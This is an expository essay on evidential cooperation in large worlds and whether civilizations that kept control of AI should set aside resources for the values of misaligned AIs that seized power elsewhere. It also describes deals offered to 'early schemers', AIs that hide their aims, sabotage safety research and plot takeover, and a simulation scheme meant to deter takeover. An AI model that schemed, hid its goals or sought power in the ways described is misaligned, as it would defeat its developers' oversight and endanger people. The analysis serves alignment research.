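# Evidential cooperation in large worlds and the values of misaligned AIs

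## Background on evidential decision theory, large worlds and misaligned AI

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should choose. It holds that when distant agents reason much as you do, your choice to promote their values is evidence that they are promoting yours, which gives you a reason to do so. Oesterheld (2017) introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, with agents in mind who are spread across a universe too large for most of them ever to meet. Some of those agents may be artificial intelligences that took over from the species that built them, and it is an open question whether ECL also gives a reason to promote the values of such AIs.

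Consider a civilization that developed advanced AI and kept control of it. One of its early systems wanted something alien, such as to arrange as much matter as possible into a certain kind of crystal, and tried to do so. The engineers noticed in time and shut it down. Centuries later, the civilization is deciding what to do with the galaxies within its reach, and somebody proposes setting aside, say, a thousandth of them for crystals. Nobody there likes crystals, and the AI that wanted them no longer runs, so it can't reciprocate. The argument for the proposal is that in other places, too far away for any signal to reach, an AI of this kind gained control and must decide whether to set aside a little for the sort of thing this civilization values.

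In the 2023 post *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden uses "misaligned AI" to mean an AI whose values differ greatly from what the species that built it intended. An AI that faithfully shares the values of the very strange aliens who built it therefore counts as aligned. A human-aligned civilization, on Earth or elsewhere, is one that kept control of its AIs and pursues human or human-like values. In an AI-run civilization, a misaligned AI controls the resources. The proposal is that human-aligned civilizations should use some of their resources to benefit the values of misaligned AIs, because doing so is evidence about what AI-run civilizations do. Philosophers have long disputed whether this kind of evidence can be a reason to act, usually by discussing a much smaller case.

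### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) gives one version of a thought experiment in which you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. The "defect" button adds $1 to your own payoff, and the "cooperate" button adds $2 to your copy's. You will never meet, nobody will learn what either of you did, and you care only about your own money. If you both cooperate, you each get $2. If you both defect, you each get $1. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

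Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects an act causes count in its favour. An agent who follows CDT weighs the possible outcomes of each option by their probabilities. Those probabilities may vary with the option, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the dependence has to be causal and not merely evidential. Your button has no effect on your copy, and whatever the copy does, you get a dollar more by defecting, so you defect. The copy follows the same rule and defects too, so you each get $1.

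Evidential decision theory (EDT) says you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed, counting what it tells you about things it does not cause. Suppose you and a copy of you in another room each press a button to either give the other $2 (cooperate) or take $1 (defect). If p is the probability that your copy cooperates given that you do, and q is the probability that it cooperates given that you defect, then cooperating has an expected value of 2p dollars and defecting 1 + 2q. EDT therefore recommends cooperating whenever p − q is more than one half. With an exact copy whose brain works deterministically, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating is worth $2 and defecting $1. Causal decision theory uses the same probability for p and q, because your choice does not affect what your copy does, so defecting is always worth $1 more.

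The difference p − q measures acausal influence, the degree to which your choosing an act raises the probability that another agent, whom you cannot affect causally, chooses the corresponding act. Chi and Aldred consider a series of agents, starting with a copy of you who differs only in the colour of her shoes, followed by a copy made a year ago and living elsewhere, an identical twin, a random human, a random alien, and finally a random intelligent being of any sort, including AIs. Your influence presumably shrinks along the series. At some point p − q drops below one half, and from there on an evidential reasoner also defects in this two-player game.

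EDT is a minority view among philosophers who take a side. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a visible thousand dollars untouched. One-boxers, who choose as EDT recommends, leave the thousand and expect the million. Two-boxers take both, because the closed box is already full or empty and nothing they do now can change that. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are essentially the same. He pointed out that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it, which means a copy of you in another room can serve as the predictor. Oesterheld reports a survey that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about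 20% favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. Oesterheld himself finds the case against CDT much stronger. The usual complaint against EDT is that it has you arranging to receive good news when you should be bringing good things about, and this applies with full force to cooperation between civilizations that will never hear from each other.

Other decision theories also recommend cooperation here. Functional decision theory tells you to choose as if you were settling the output of the decision procedure that you and your copy both run. For two agents with identical source code, it gives the same answer as EDT, and Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that some variants of CDT do too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for a similar idea in 1983, which he called superrationality. He reasoned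 that if I am no different from other rational people, their reasoning will lead them to the same choice as mine. Oesterheld retells his thought experiment as a donation game in which twenty people each receive a letter and answer C or D. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. If everyone answers D, each gets $5, and if everyone answers C, each gets $38.

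In the donation game, the more players there are, the less influence an evidential reasoner needs over each of them for cooperation to be worthwhile. Suppose that her answering C raises the probability of C by p for each of the other 19 players. She gives up $5 and expects 19 × $2 × p = $38p in return, so she should cooperate if p exceeds about 0.13. The threshold was one half against a single copy, and it would be tiny with a million players.

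Oesterheld argues that this reasoning usually doesn't apply to the billions of other people in ordinary life because we know too much about them. He imagines a postal worker who makes nearly flawless predictions and who, as he takes your card marked C, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you no longer have an evidential reason to cooperate. This problem doesn't arise with agents you can never observe, because your best evidence about what they will do is your own reasoning and what you can work out about minds in general.

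### Why a large world, and who is in it

The philosopher Leslie (1991) had already combined the idea of a double with that of a distance too great for any causal influence to cross. He imagined a universe in two halves, with a double of himself in the other half, and wrote of "quasi-causing" what the double does. If he wanted a bird killed there, he had only to throw a stone here. This example relies on a demanding assumption, that there is an exact double in the right place. ECL requires less similarity but many more agents, and whether there are enough of them depends on cosmology.

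Chi and Aldred list three ways in which the world could be large enough, any one of which would suffice. First, space may be infinite. Cosmologists measure the observable universe to be very nearly flat, and if space is flat or negatively curved throughout and has no unusual topology, it is infinite. Even if it is finite, Chi and Aldred expect it to be many times the size of the observable universe. Second, eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe, would make our universe one bubble among many. Third, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is an enormous and growing number of parallel branches, many of them inhabited. Treutlein, who cites the physicist Max Tegmark on multiverses, also thinks it probable that the universe is large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilizations.

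None of this is observation. No measurement of finite precision can establish that space is exactly flat, and nobody can check that the region beyond our horizon resembles the region inside it. If the universe is finite, the number of civilizations also turns on how rare intelligent life is, on which estimates differ widely. To a reader who thinks a small world more likely, Chi and Aldred offer an argument from expected value: your choice has far more acausal influence if the world is large, so most of what is at stake in the choice lies in that possibility, and you should act mainly with it in mind. That seems right as long as the possibility is a serious one, which current cosmology makes it. (An infinite world has a further difficulty, since totals of value over infinitely many places may not be well defined. The literature on infinite ethics deals with that, and ECL shares the difficulty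 with every other theory that adds up value across the whole universe.)

Besides being numerous, the agents have to reason like you and want different things. If they wanted the same things, you would do best to pursue your own values and count on them to do likewise. Many-worlds branches contain people extremely similar to us, whom we influence strongly, but they probably share our values anyway, so we have less to gain from cooperating with them. For other agents, the hope is that their reasoning converges even though their values don't. Chi and Aldred think that if there is one correct way to reason, minds will tend towards it, and that if there is none, successful agents will still tend to think alike because some ways of thinking work better. Neither argument obviously applies to goals, since an agent can be very good at decision theory and care only about crystals.

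### Oesterheld's statement of ECL

Oesterheld's central claim is that agents across such a universe are already in something like the donation game. Some of their decisions correlate, their goals differ, they can't affect one another, and each can sometimes do a lot for another's values while setting back her own only a little.

Oesterheld gives the example of an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place where hardly any suffering is left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 unit to her and to others who share her concern, or she can build a flourishing society, full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Without cooperation, she would reduce the suffering. But far away there is probably an agent in the opposite position, who cares mostly about art and interesting things, has nearly all of them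 that her world can hold, and has neglected a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two think alike, the first agent's decision to build the society is evidence that the second will relieve the suffering, and the first agent gains more from that than she gave up. Oesterheld concludes that, as a rule of thumb, an agent should serve other agents' goals whenever they gain much more than she loses. The rule is worth following because of gains from trade, the surplus that exists when a transfer benefits the receiver's values more than it sets back the giver's.

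A civilization acting on ECL can help agents who could never help it, so long as its choice correlates with the choices of others who can. Chi and Aldred illustrate this with three agents who know that they reason alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. No two of them can trade, because none of them can give to the agent who can give to them. But each faces the same abstract choice, to keep or to give, so A's giving is evidence that C gives. If all three give, they get $7, $4 and $5, instead of the $1, $1 and $2 they get if all three keep.

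To gain from ECL, an agent has to care what happens far away. Finnveden calls your values universe-wide if a large enough impact of your acts outside our light cone (the region that anything sent from here at the speed of light could ever reach) would dominate your judgement of which act is best. Someone who wants less suffering, wherever it occurs, has universe-wide values, but someone who wants only her own descendants to prosper does not, and ECL offers her nothing. The agent receiving the benefit must also care about distant events. An AI that wants crystals only on its home planet gains nothing from crystals in another galaxy, so no one far away can do it a favour. Few humans have only universe-wide values, so Finnveden also addresses people who hold such values among others, and advises them on what to bargain for on behalf of those values.

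### A toy model with money

Chi and Aldred use a model with 1,000,000 agents to illustrate how much correlation cooperation requires. You and 9,999 others share the same values. The other 990,000 want things that are neutral to you, such as paperclips, a stock example of a goal that only an odd AI would have. Each agent can defect, producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over all million agents' values. Your choice raises the probability that any given agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

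| What your choice brings to your values | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| From your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Through agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Through agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

A causal theorist considers only the first row, where defecting does much better, but that advantage is small compared with the amounts in the other two rows. If you defect, you can expect about 20 more of the agents who share your values to defect too, producing $1 each. Almost all the return on cooperating comes from agents with other values. If you cooperate, you can expect about 990 more of them to cooperate, and each gives you three cents because your group makes up one hundredth of the population.

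The lead of $30 over $21 depends on the inputs, and a little algebra (again as an illustration) makes plain on which. Let G be the factor by which cooperating produces more value than defecting, here 3. Let s be the share of agents with your values, here 0.01, and r the ratio of your influence over agents with other values to your influence over agents with yours, here 0.5. In a very large population, cooperating beats defecting when

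G × (s + (1 − s) × r) > 1.

When G is 3 and s is 0.01, cooperating earns more than defecting only if r exceeds roughly one third. Chi and Aldred's value of 0.5 is above that threshold. If r were 0.25, cooperating would earn about $15 and defecting would still earn $21.

The condition does not depend on the size of the population or the absolute strength of your influence. Chi and Aldred stress this because many people's first reaction to ECL is that their influence over an alien must be far too weak to matter. The weakness of your influence does matter in a small world. If both probabilities are a hundred times smaller and there are still a million agents, defecting wins, $1.20 to about 33 cents, because your own dollar is now most of what there is to gain. If the population is also a hundred times larger, the totals return to $21 and $30. The large-world premise therefore makes your own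 direct payoff unimportant, so the decision depends on the ratio r and the gains from trade.

The model is crude in other ways. If everyone shared your values, cooperating would yield $3 and defecting $1, but this difference comes from how the payoffs are set up, not from trade. Chi and Aldred say that a larger share of like-minded agents favours cooperation in some models and counts against it in others. Across the models, they say, ECL matters more the more you influence agents who want something different. They simply assume that r is 0.5, and DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

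### A small literature

Very few people have written about any of this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), a reading list that the research organisation has since extended, lists 23 papers, posts and talks from 2017 to 2025. Most are blog posts or talks, including eight posts that Finnveden wrote in 2023, and none date from 2019 to 2022. Oesterheld's and Treutlein's papers are the long technical treatments, and Treutlein wrote the first version of his in 2018.

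Some of the work on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) was done at the Center on Long-Term Risk and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. The Center now describes ECL as "not currently one of our research priorities". Little has been written about ECL, and even less about how it applies to misaligned AIs. Finnveden, the main author on that question, thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about distant AIs than about distant aliens who evolved, because an AI's mind and the decisions it faces probably differ more from ours. He does not know whether ECL gives us any reason to care more about what such AIs want.

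## The argument that human-aligned civilizations should partly serve AI values

Finnveden's doubt about AIs concerns one step in a longer argument. The argument has five premises, which start with claims about the universe and lead to advice on how to divide up galaxies.

1. The universe contains many human-aligned civilizations and many AI-run ones, and both sorts include some with universe-wide values.
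2. What an act tells you about distant choices counts for or against it, even though it doesn't cause those choices.
3. When a human-aligned civilization gives resources to AI values, this is evidence that AI-run civilizations give resources to human-like values.
4. There are gains from trade, so that human-like values can get more out of the exchange than they put in, and AI values can too.
5. Human-aligned civilizations can find out roughly what such AIs value, and can provide it.

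If all five hold, human-aligned civilizations have a reason to spend some of their resources on AI values, but the argument doesn't determine how much.

The argument also depends on AIs accepting the same premises with the roles exchanged. An AI in charge of a civilization will give to human-like values only if it cares what happens far away, counts non-causal evidence, and expects its own giving to go together with giving by human-aligned civilizations. If nearly all AIs fail one of these conditions, a gift of crystals is not evidence of anything that would benefit human-like values. Finnveden warns that misaligned AIs might by default lack universe-wide values and have no sympathy for ECL.

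The rest of premise 1 is easier to accept for anyone who accepts that the world is large. Among a vast number of civilizations that build advanced AI, some will keep control of it and others won't, unless one outcome is nearly inevitable. Premise 3, which Finnveden doubts, is the weakest of the five, but we will assume for now that it holds.

### Who pays whom

ECL supports the gift of crystals because of what AIs that won elsewhere do in return. It does not support the gift as compensation for the AI that the civilization shut down, since that AI gives nothing back.

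Oesterheld's donation ladder thought experiment explains why the defeated AI can't be the one to make the sacrifice. People stand in a long line, and each can either take $2 or add $5 to the payoff of the next in line. If nobody knows her place, each person expects somebody ahead of her who reasons as she does. Her own cooperation is then evidence that she will receive $5, so she should cooperate. If everyone knows her place, the person at the head knows that nobody can give her anything, so she takes the $2. The second person foresees this and also takes the $2, and so on down the line.

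A civilization alone with the AI it has defeated is at the head of the line, because it can help the AI and knows that the AI can't help it. It isn't in that position with AIs that won elsewhere. Those AIs control resources that the civilization would like to see put to other uses, and its victory at home doesn't change what they can do for human-like values.

Most of the loss to human-like values also occurs in other civilizations. If a human-aligned civilization's decision to give is evidence about what AI-run civilizations do, it is presumably at least as good evidence about what other human-aligned ones do, and human-like values lose whatever those give away. Treutlein's model includes both effects. In a large population, human-like values gain if they receive more through AI-run civilizations than they lose through human-aligned ones, with each amount weighted by how common that kind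 of civilization is.

The AIs that promote human-like values need not be ones that human-aligned civilizations can help, just as no two of Chi and Aldred's three agents could trade. Oesterheld gives the example of Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation can be conscious. Luca can benefit the inhabitants of purely computational universes, who care about his world, with little loss to his own values. Oesterheld thinks he should, although nothing they do in their universes matters to him. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants something no human-aligned civilization could make might still promote human-like values if it thinks others can make what it wants.

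But the crystals are useful only to agents that want crystals. The defeated AI matters because it is the civilization's best evidence for guessing what the misaligned AIs in power elsewhere want.

### What a defeated AI reveals about the winners

This sample is biased because it contains only AIs that lost. Suppose two kinds of AI bid for power equally often. Patient AIs want crystals everywhere and win one bid in ten. Hasty AIs want a high number on a reward counter in their own machine and win one bid in a hundred. If each kind makes a thousand bids, the losers are 900 patient AIs and 990 hasty ones, and the winners are 100 patient AIs and 10 hasty ones. Anyone who studied only the losers would conclude that slightly more than half of misaligned AIs care about counters, even though patient AIs outnumber hasty ones ten to one among those in power.

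The size of the bias depends on why the AI failed. If it failed because an engineer happened to read a log, then a large enough world contains a similar civilization where nobody read the log and the same AI succeeded. In that case, the failed AI's values are as good a sample as those of a successful one. If it failed because its goal made it reckless, few successful AIs will share that goal. The civilization can investigate this by examining how close its AI came to succeeding and which of its traits led to its detection.

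Cooperators can expect a return only from winning AIs that also have universe-wide values and cooperate on ECL's grounds. Oesterheld argues that cooperators can safely exclude anybody who doesn't cooperate in this way at all. Every cooperator knows that this rule won't exclude her, so adopting it gives her no reason to fear exclusion by others. He considers any stricter rule risky, because a cooperator who looks for grounds to exclude others has reason to expect that they are doing the same to her. A captured AI that never thought about decision theory might still have a goal that is common among cooperating winners, depending on whether goals and decision theories vary independently. Its goal would be a worse guide to theirs if, say, the AIs that take ECL seriously mostly have different goals, or if they seldom try to seize power.

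An AI that took control a million years ago may also have since revised its goal or handed over to a successor, while the captured AI's goal dates from its early days. Oesterheld raises the general question of how far to idealize other agents' preferences, for example by correcting for their biases. The civilization with the crystal AI must choose between the crystals that the AI asked for and whatever the AI would have asked for after long reflection.

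Training may also leave every misaligned AI with a slightly different goal, in which case crystals made to the captured AI's exact specification might please hardly any others. To compare widely shared concerns with rarer ones, Finnveden weights each by the number and power of the agents who hold it, multiplied by the average correlation with them. A concern held by ten times as many agents, but with half the average correlation, gets five times the weight. A civilization that applied this to AIs would first look for what many winning AIs have in common, and only then consider the details of what its captured AI wants. For aliens, Finnveden relies on basic guesses, such as that they prefer more space to less and cooperative neighbours to quarrelsome ones. A civilization with a captured AI has more evidence, since it can question the system and study how it works, but an AI that tried to take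 over may have lied about what it wanted.

Working out a precise compromise among all cooperators for each decision would be impractical. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* therefore suggests rules of thumb, such as helping other cooperators' values considerably when this can be done at little sacrifice, and not harming them for small gains. Finnveden expects future civilizations to do better than we could, because they will know much more about which values exist and will be deciding directly what to do with the universe. This somewhat eases the concern about premise 5, though it assumes that the AIs in power learn equally well what human-aligned civilizations want.

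### The causal objection and the Evidentialist's Wager

A causal decision theorist rejects premise 2, which the rest of the argument depends on. In her view, the gift can't influence AIs elsewhere and is at most evidence that they cooperate too. Whatever those AIs do, a civilization is better off keeping the thousandth of its resources that it would have given away.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) offers a reply that doesn't depend on refuting her. It argues that altruists who are unsure between CDT and EDT should usually act on EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right, because the existence of distant agents who decide as they do raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

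Their main example is Newcomb's problem with medicine. The first box holds one dose of a life-saving cure. The second holds ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the second box is better by 8.8 lives according to EDT, while taking both is better by one life according to CDT. An altruist with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, who weighs these stakes by her credences, takes both boxes. If distant agents face the same choice, the stakes according to CDT are still one life, because she has no influence on them. The stakes according to EDT grow with the number of such agents, and once they are 11.25 times as large, she should take only the second box. If her taking only that box makes each distant agent one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 such agents are enough. MacAskill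 and colleagues think the real number of agents could be far larger, and cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length.

The wager relies on hedging, which means giving weight to a theory you think is probably false when a lot is at stake if it is true. To make hedging plausible, MacAskill and colleagues present two further pairs of boxes. In the first pair, the open box holds a stick of gum, and the closed box holds a million doses if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box seems right, since the most you give up is some gum. In the second pair, the open box holds a million doses, and the closed box holds another million and the gum if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the closed box. Here it seems right to take both. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases and CDT recommends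 taking two, so someone who hedges can agree with both intuitions, but someone who strictly follows either theory cannot. They also mention their own experiment, in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT.

The wager has several weak points, some of which its proponents admit. A rule for weighing decision theories is itself a kind of decision theory, and one can be unsure of it too, so one needs a further rule for weighing such rules, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They also concede that one can't give zero credence to a rival rule called My Favourite Theory, which tells you to follow whichever decision theory you find most probable. A civilization that followed this rule and was confident in causal decision theory would keep its galaxies for its own values.

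Hedging also requires a common scale for the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues propose that CDT and EDT share one value function, because they disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are. They also give a case in which this scale doesn't favour EDT in a large world, as a critic might say it was bound to. You face two boxes of money for charity. Your evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, and his choice matches yours. He will give his money to an anti-charity, where each dollar undoes a dollar's worth of good. This halves the stakes for EDT, to $4,800, while for CDT they remain $10,000.

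The evil twin raises the harder question of whether distant agents who choose as you do will do good or harm by your values. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be a striking coincidence if the good and harm balanced exactly, so the stakes for EDT will be high either way, but I don't think this settles the question.

EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so if she has no idea which group is larger, her expectations for the two can cancel even if the groups differ in size. Their better, inductive argument is that unless she has grounds for thinking herself unusual, she should expect more agents to choose as she does than to choose the opposite. This supports a correlation between her choices and theirs, but it doesn't show that they want anything she would call good.

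In an infinite world, infinitely many people receive the cure whatever you choose, which makes the options hard to rank. MacAskill and colleagues rank them by comparing their expected value in larger and larger regions around the agent. The wager succeeds on this method, but the method conflicts with the principle that a world is better if some people in it are better off and nobody is worse off. The method also makes the wager succeed for any credence in EDT above zero. A civilization that thought EDT had a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct would have to base decisions about whole galaxies on it, and many people would rather give up the wager than accept that.

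Even if the wager works, it only magnifies EDT's verdict. In the medical case, every distant agent who acts as you do saves lives, so you count them all as gains. When a human-aligned civilization gives to AI values, it counts the AI-run civilizations that give to human values as gains, but the human-aligned ones that also give to AI values as losses. Both the gains and the losses grow with the size of the world. If the losses are larger, EDT and CDT both imply that the civilization should keep everything, so there is no disagreement between them to hedge against. Somebody who accepts the wager can weaken premise 2 to the claim that EDT deserves some credence, but she still needs premises 3 and 4.

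### Where the surplus could come from

Suppose human-like values are linear in resources, as they are for a total utilitarian who thinks twice as many happy people are twice as good, and an AI likewise wants as many crystals as possible. If a human-aligned civilization and an AI-run one each devote a thousandth of their galaxies to the other's values, human-like values lose a thousandth in one place and gain a thousandth in another. Neither side is better off, and if the two choices are imperfectly correlated, human-like values lose out in expectation.

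The exchange is worth making if returns diminish within each civilization. The first galaxy that an AI-run civilization devotes to human-like values may then do far more for those values than the last of many galaxies that a human-aligned civilization devotes to them. The table illustrates this with equal numbers of human-aligned and AI-run civilizations, all equally rich and all giving the same share of their resources. The entries show total value according to human-like values, set at 100 when every civilization keeps everything.

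| Share each civilization gives | Linear returns | Square-root returns within each civilization | Square-root returns on the universe-wide total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 126 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 141 | 100 |

In the square-root case, giving up a thousandth means human-like values lose about 0.05% of what they had and gain about 3.2%. Treutlein uses square-root and logarithmic returns in his examples and finds larger gains with logarithmic returns because they diminish faster.

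The last column may be surprising, because someone can have diminishing returns and still gain nothing from the exchange. She might care about happy planets everywhere but think that the trillionth adds less than the first. The exchange doesn't change the total resources devoted to happy planets, so it doesn't change any value that depends only on that total. If human-aligned civilizations are more numerous, they could give away more than they get back, but this would reduce their total. The exchange could benefit such values only as insurance. A civilization that doesn't know how many others are controlled by humans or AIs might prefer a guaranteed half of all resources to a gamble between nearly all and nearly none.

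So it matters whether anyone's values have diminishing returns within each civilization. The people who most clearly care about the whole universe are often total utilitarians, whose values are linear. Someone who wants every inhabited region to contain some art or kindness does have such values, but it is less clear that she weighs regions in a way that lets distant ones outweigh her own. The same question arises for AIs, and an AI that maximizes the quantity of crystals seems to have linear values.

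Civilizations with linear values can still gain from trade if they need different resources. Suppose each civilization has one unit of energy and one of matter. By human-like values, the energy is worth 0.9, because minds need energy to run, and the matter is worth 0.1. For the crystal AI, these figures are reversed. If each civilization uses both units for its own values, each side gets 1. If human-aligned civilizations turn their matter into crystals and AI-run civilizations use their energy for minds, each side gets 1.8. The gain disappears only when both sides want the same resource and use it equally well.

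Some goals also take few resources to serve. Finnveden suggests that an AI moved by ECL might leave the species that built it a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing it. An AI with galaxies at its disposal would give up almost nothing by doing this. It is also a case of comparative advantage, in which each side does what it gives up least to do, compared with the other, since no distant civilization can save those people with any amount of resources. Finnveden adds the condition that somebody far away must value the survival of such a species more than the other things an AI could do for them with the same resources. A strict total utilitarian might prefer that the AI use the solar system for as many happy minds as would fit.

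The gains also shrink quickly as each side thinks the other rarer. Suppose again that returns follow a square root, and that both sides believe the other sort runs a share p of all civilizations. Treutlein argues that this share can also reflect doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough. If p is one half, the best arrangement is for each side to give half its resources, and each gains 41%. If p is a quarter, the best gift is a tenth and the gain is about 5%. If p is a tenth, the best gift is roughly 1% and the gain is 0.6%. These figures are a worked illustration of his setup. Treutlein calls this a double decrease, because the others give less and fewer of them give. With logarithmic returns, the decline is slower.

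### Three test cases

A defeated AI might have wanted no AI, itself included, ever to be in charge of anything. A human-aligned civilization could serve that goal while giving up little, but such an AI would hand back any power it won, so no AI of this kind runs a civilization. In Treutlein's model, a type of agent can't benefit you if you are certain it doesn't exist elsewhere. One could still argue for serving the goal using Luca's reasoning that helping powerless cooperators is evidence that others will help you. But human-aligned civilizations don't need that help. They hold power in many places, so an AI that serves only the values of those in power will serve theirs, and they lose little if everybody adopts that rule. Any reason to honour this AI's wish has to come from somewhere else, such as a bargain that both sides would have made before either knew who would win.

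Next, suppose that the AI wanted as many minds as possible in pain. Many winning AIs might share this goal, and it might be easy to serve, but the premise about gains from trade fails. Each unit of what the AI wants is far worse by human-like values than a unit of crystals, and the harm would occur in every human-aligned civilization that makes the same choice. The evil twin's anti-charity is the extreme case, in which whatever one side gains the other loses, so no exchange can help both. Human-aligned civilizations could still serve any harmless goals that such an AI also has. They also have much to gain from AIs that cause suffering only as a by-product, because those AIs could stop while giving up little of what they want.

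Finally, take an AI that cares only about the reward counter in its own machine. The civilization that defeated it could run up the counter using very few resources, and may have other reasons to do so. But a similar AI that won elsewhere would care only about its own counter, so it would gain nothing from this and would have no ECL reason to devote resources to human-like values. An AI that cares mostly about its counter but also a little about crystals everywhere might, like a person with mixed values, put a small part of its resources into the exchange, and it would want crystals in return.

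## How this argument differs from promises, simulation offers and bargains made in ignorance

A civilization might have reasons besides ECL to increase the reward counter of an AI it defeated. It may have promised to. It may want AIs that take over elsewhere to expect good treatment in return for good behaviour. It may think that it and the AI would have agreed to share before either knew who would win, or it may simply care about the AI. These reasons are easy to confuse with ECL because any of them can lead to the same gift, but they would benefit different AIs under different conditions.

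In *Three reasons to cooperate* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes three motives for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Kindness means that you care about the other player. Correlation means that she tends to decide as you do, as when two copies reason alike. Reciprocity means that she cooperates because she predicts that you will, and would have predicted otherwise if you were going to defect. ECL relies on correlation. The table compares ECL with the alternatives.

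| Reason to give | What the giver must know | What this AI must do in return | Does payment depend on this AI's conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECL | What cooperating AIs in power elsewhere want, and how far their choices go together with the giver's | Nothing | No |
| A promise | What the AI wants, and whether it kept its side | Help its developers and make no bid for power | Yes |
| A simulation offer | What the AI wants, and how it behaves once it believes it has won | Spare the humans in its world | Yes |
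| An updateless bargain | What the AI wants, and what it would have done with a victory | Nothing now, but it must have been disposed to share | Only on what it would have done |
| Moral concern | Whether the AI has interests that matter, and what would serve them | Nothing | Not necessarily, though aggression may weaken its claim |

### A promise made before the contest

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a deal that developers can offer an AI while they still have more power than it does. The deal is for "early schemers", which are misaligned AIs that hide their aims and act strategically, but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either themselves or through a successor. The developers donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI demonstrates how it is misaligned,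 stops sabotaging safety research, reports the security flaws it knows about and doesn't try to take over the company. Most of the money stays invested until the world is stable and people have better tools for checking whether the AI did what it agreed to do.

An early schemer might accept a deal because more capable AIs will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. Suppose, using invented figures, that without its help humans have a 60% chance of keeping control, a later AI has a 39% chance of taking over, and the early AI has a 1% chance. With its help, humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, and they promise it a twentieth of all resources if they do. The expected share for human values rises from 60% to 85.5%, and the early AI's rises from 1% to 4.5%. Both sides gain even if their values are linear in resources, because the later AI's expected share falls. In ECL, when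 two kinds of civilization with linear values exchange equal shares of the same resources, there is no third party whose loss could benefit them both.

Redwood Research mentions that the early AI might instead try ECL, cooperating with early schemers elsewhere that have different goals, but notes that this would require it to accept some controversial philosophy. A promise requires much less, since the offer affects what the AI does, and so even a causal decision theorist can make or accept one. But the humans pay only after they have received the help and no longer need it, so the AI may doubt that they will. Redwood Research considers this lack of credibility the main bottleneck, and suggests that developers build a record of keeping small promises and set up the foundation in advance, so that the AI relies more on the trustees than on the company.

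A civilization that rewards an AI centuries after promising to do so is keeping its word, or protecting its reputation with AIs it has yet to build. It owes the reward even if no other AI in the universe shares that AI's goal. ECL, by contrast, would give the civilization no reason to promote a goal that no AI in power holds.

### Offers to AIs that may be in a simulation

Once an AI has taken over, the humans have nothing left to offer it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that civilizations that kept control of their AIs make an offer on those humans' behalf.

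Such a civilization would simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail that a young AI couldn't tell the simulation from reality. When a misaligned AI takes over one of them, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must prevent the building of other dangerous AIs, leave the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, and write this commitment into its own code before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, so long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms the humans, or starts by testing whether its world is real, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in a simulation, so it has a reason to spare the humans.

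An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing the humans if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above one in eleven. The simulators can raise this chance by running more simulations. If one civilization in a hundred keeps control of its AI, there are 99 real takeovers for each civilization that can reward simulated AIs. Assuming that the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the real or simulated ones, each successful civilization has to give away more than 99 planets in total, for example by giving ten simulated AIs ten planets each. In general, the number of planets each successful civilization gives away must exceed the number of failed civilizations for each successful one.

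One planet may not be enough to compensate the AI, because leaving Earth habitable could delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach if it were delayed by a year, and thinks enough people would commit a ten-millionth to cover this. He concedes that a total utilitarian would reject the scheme, since it gives up more planets than it saves. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and doesn't think that extra planets full of happy people elsewhere make up for that.

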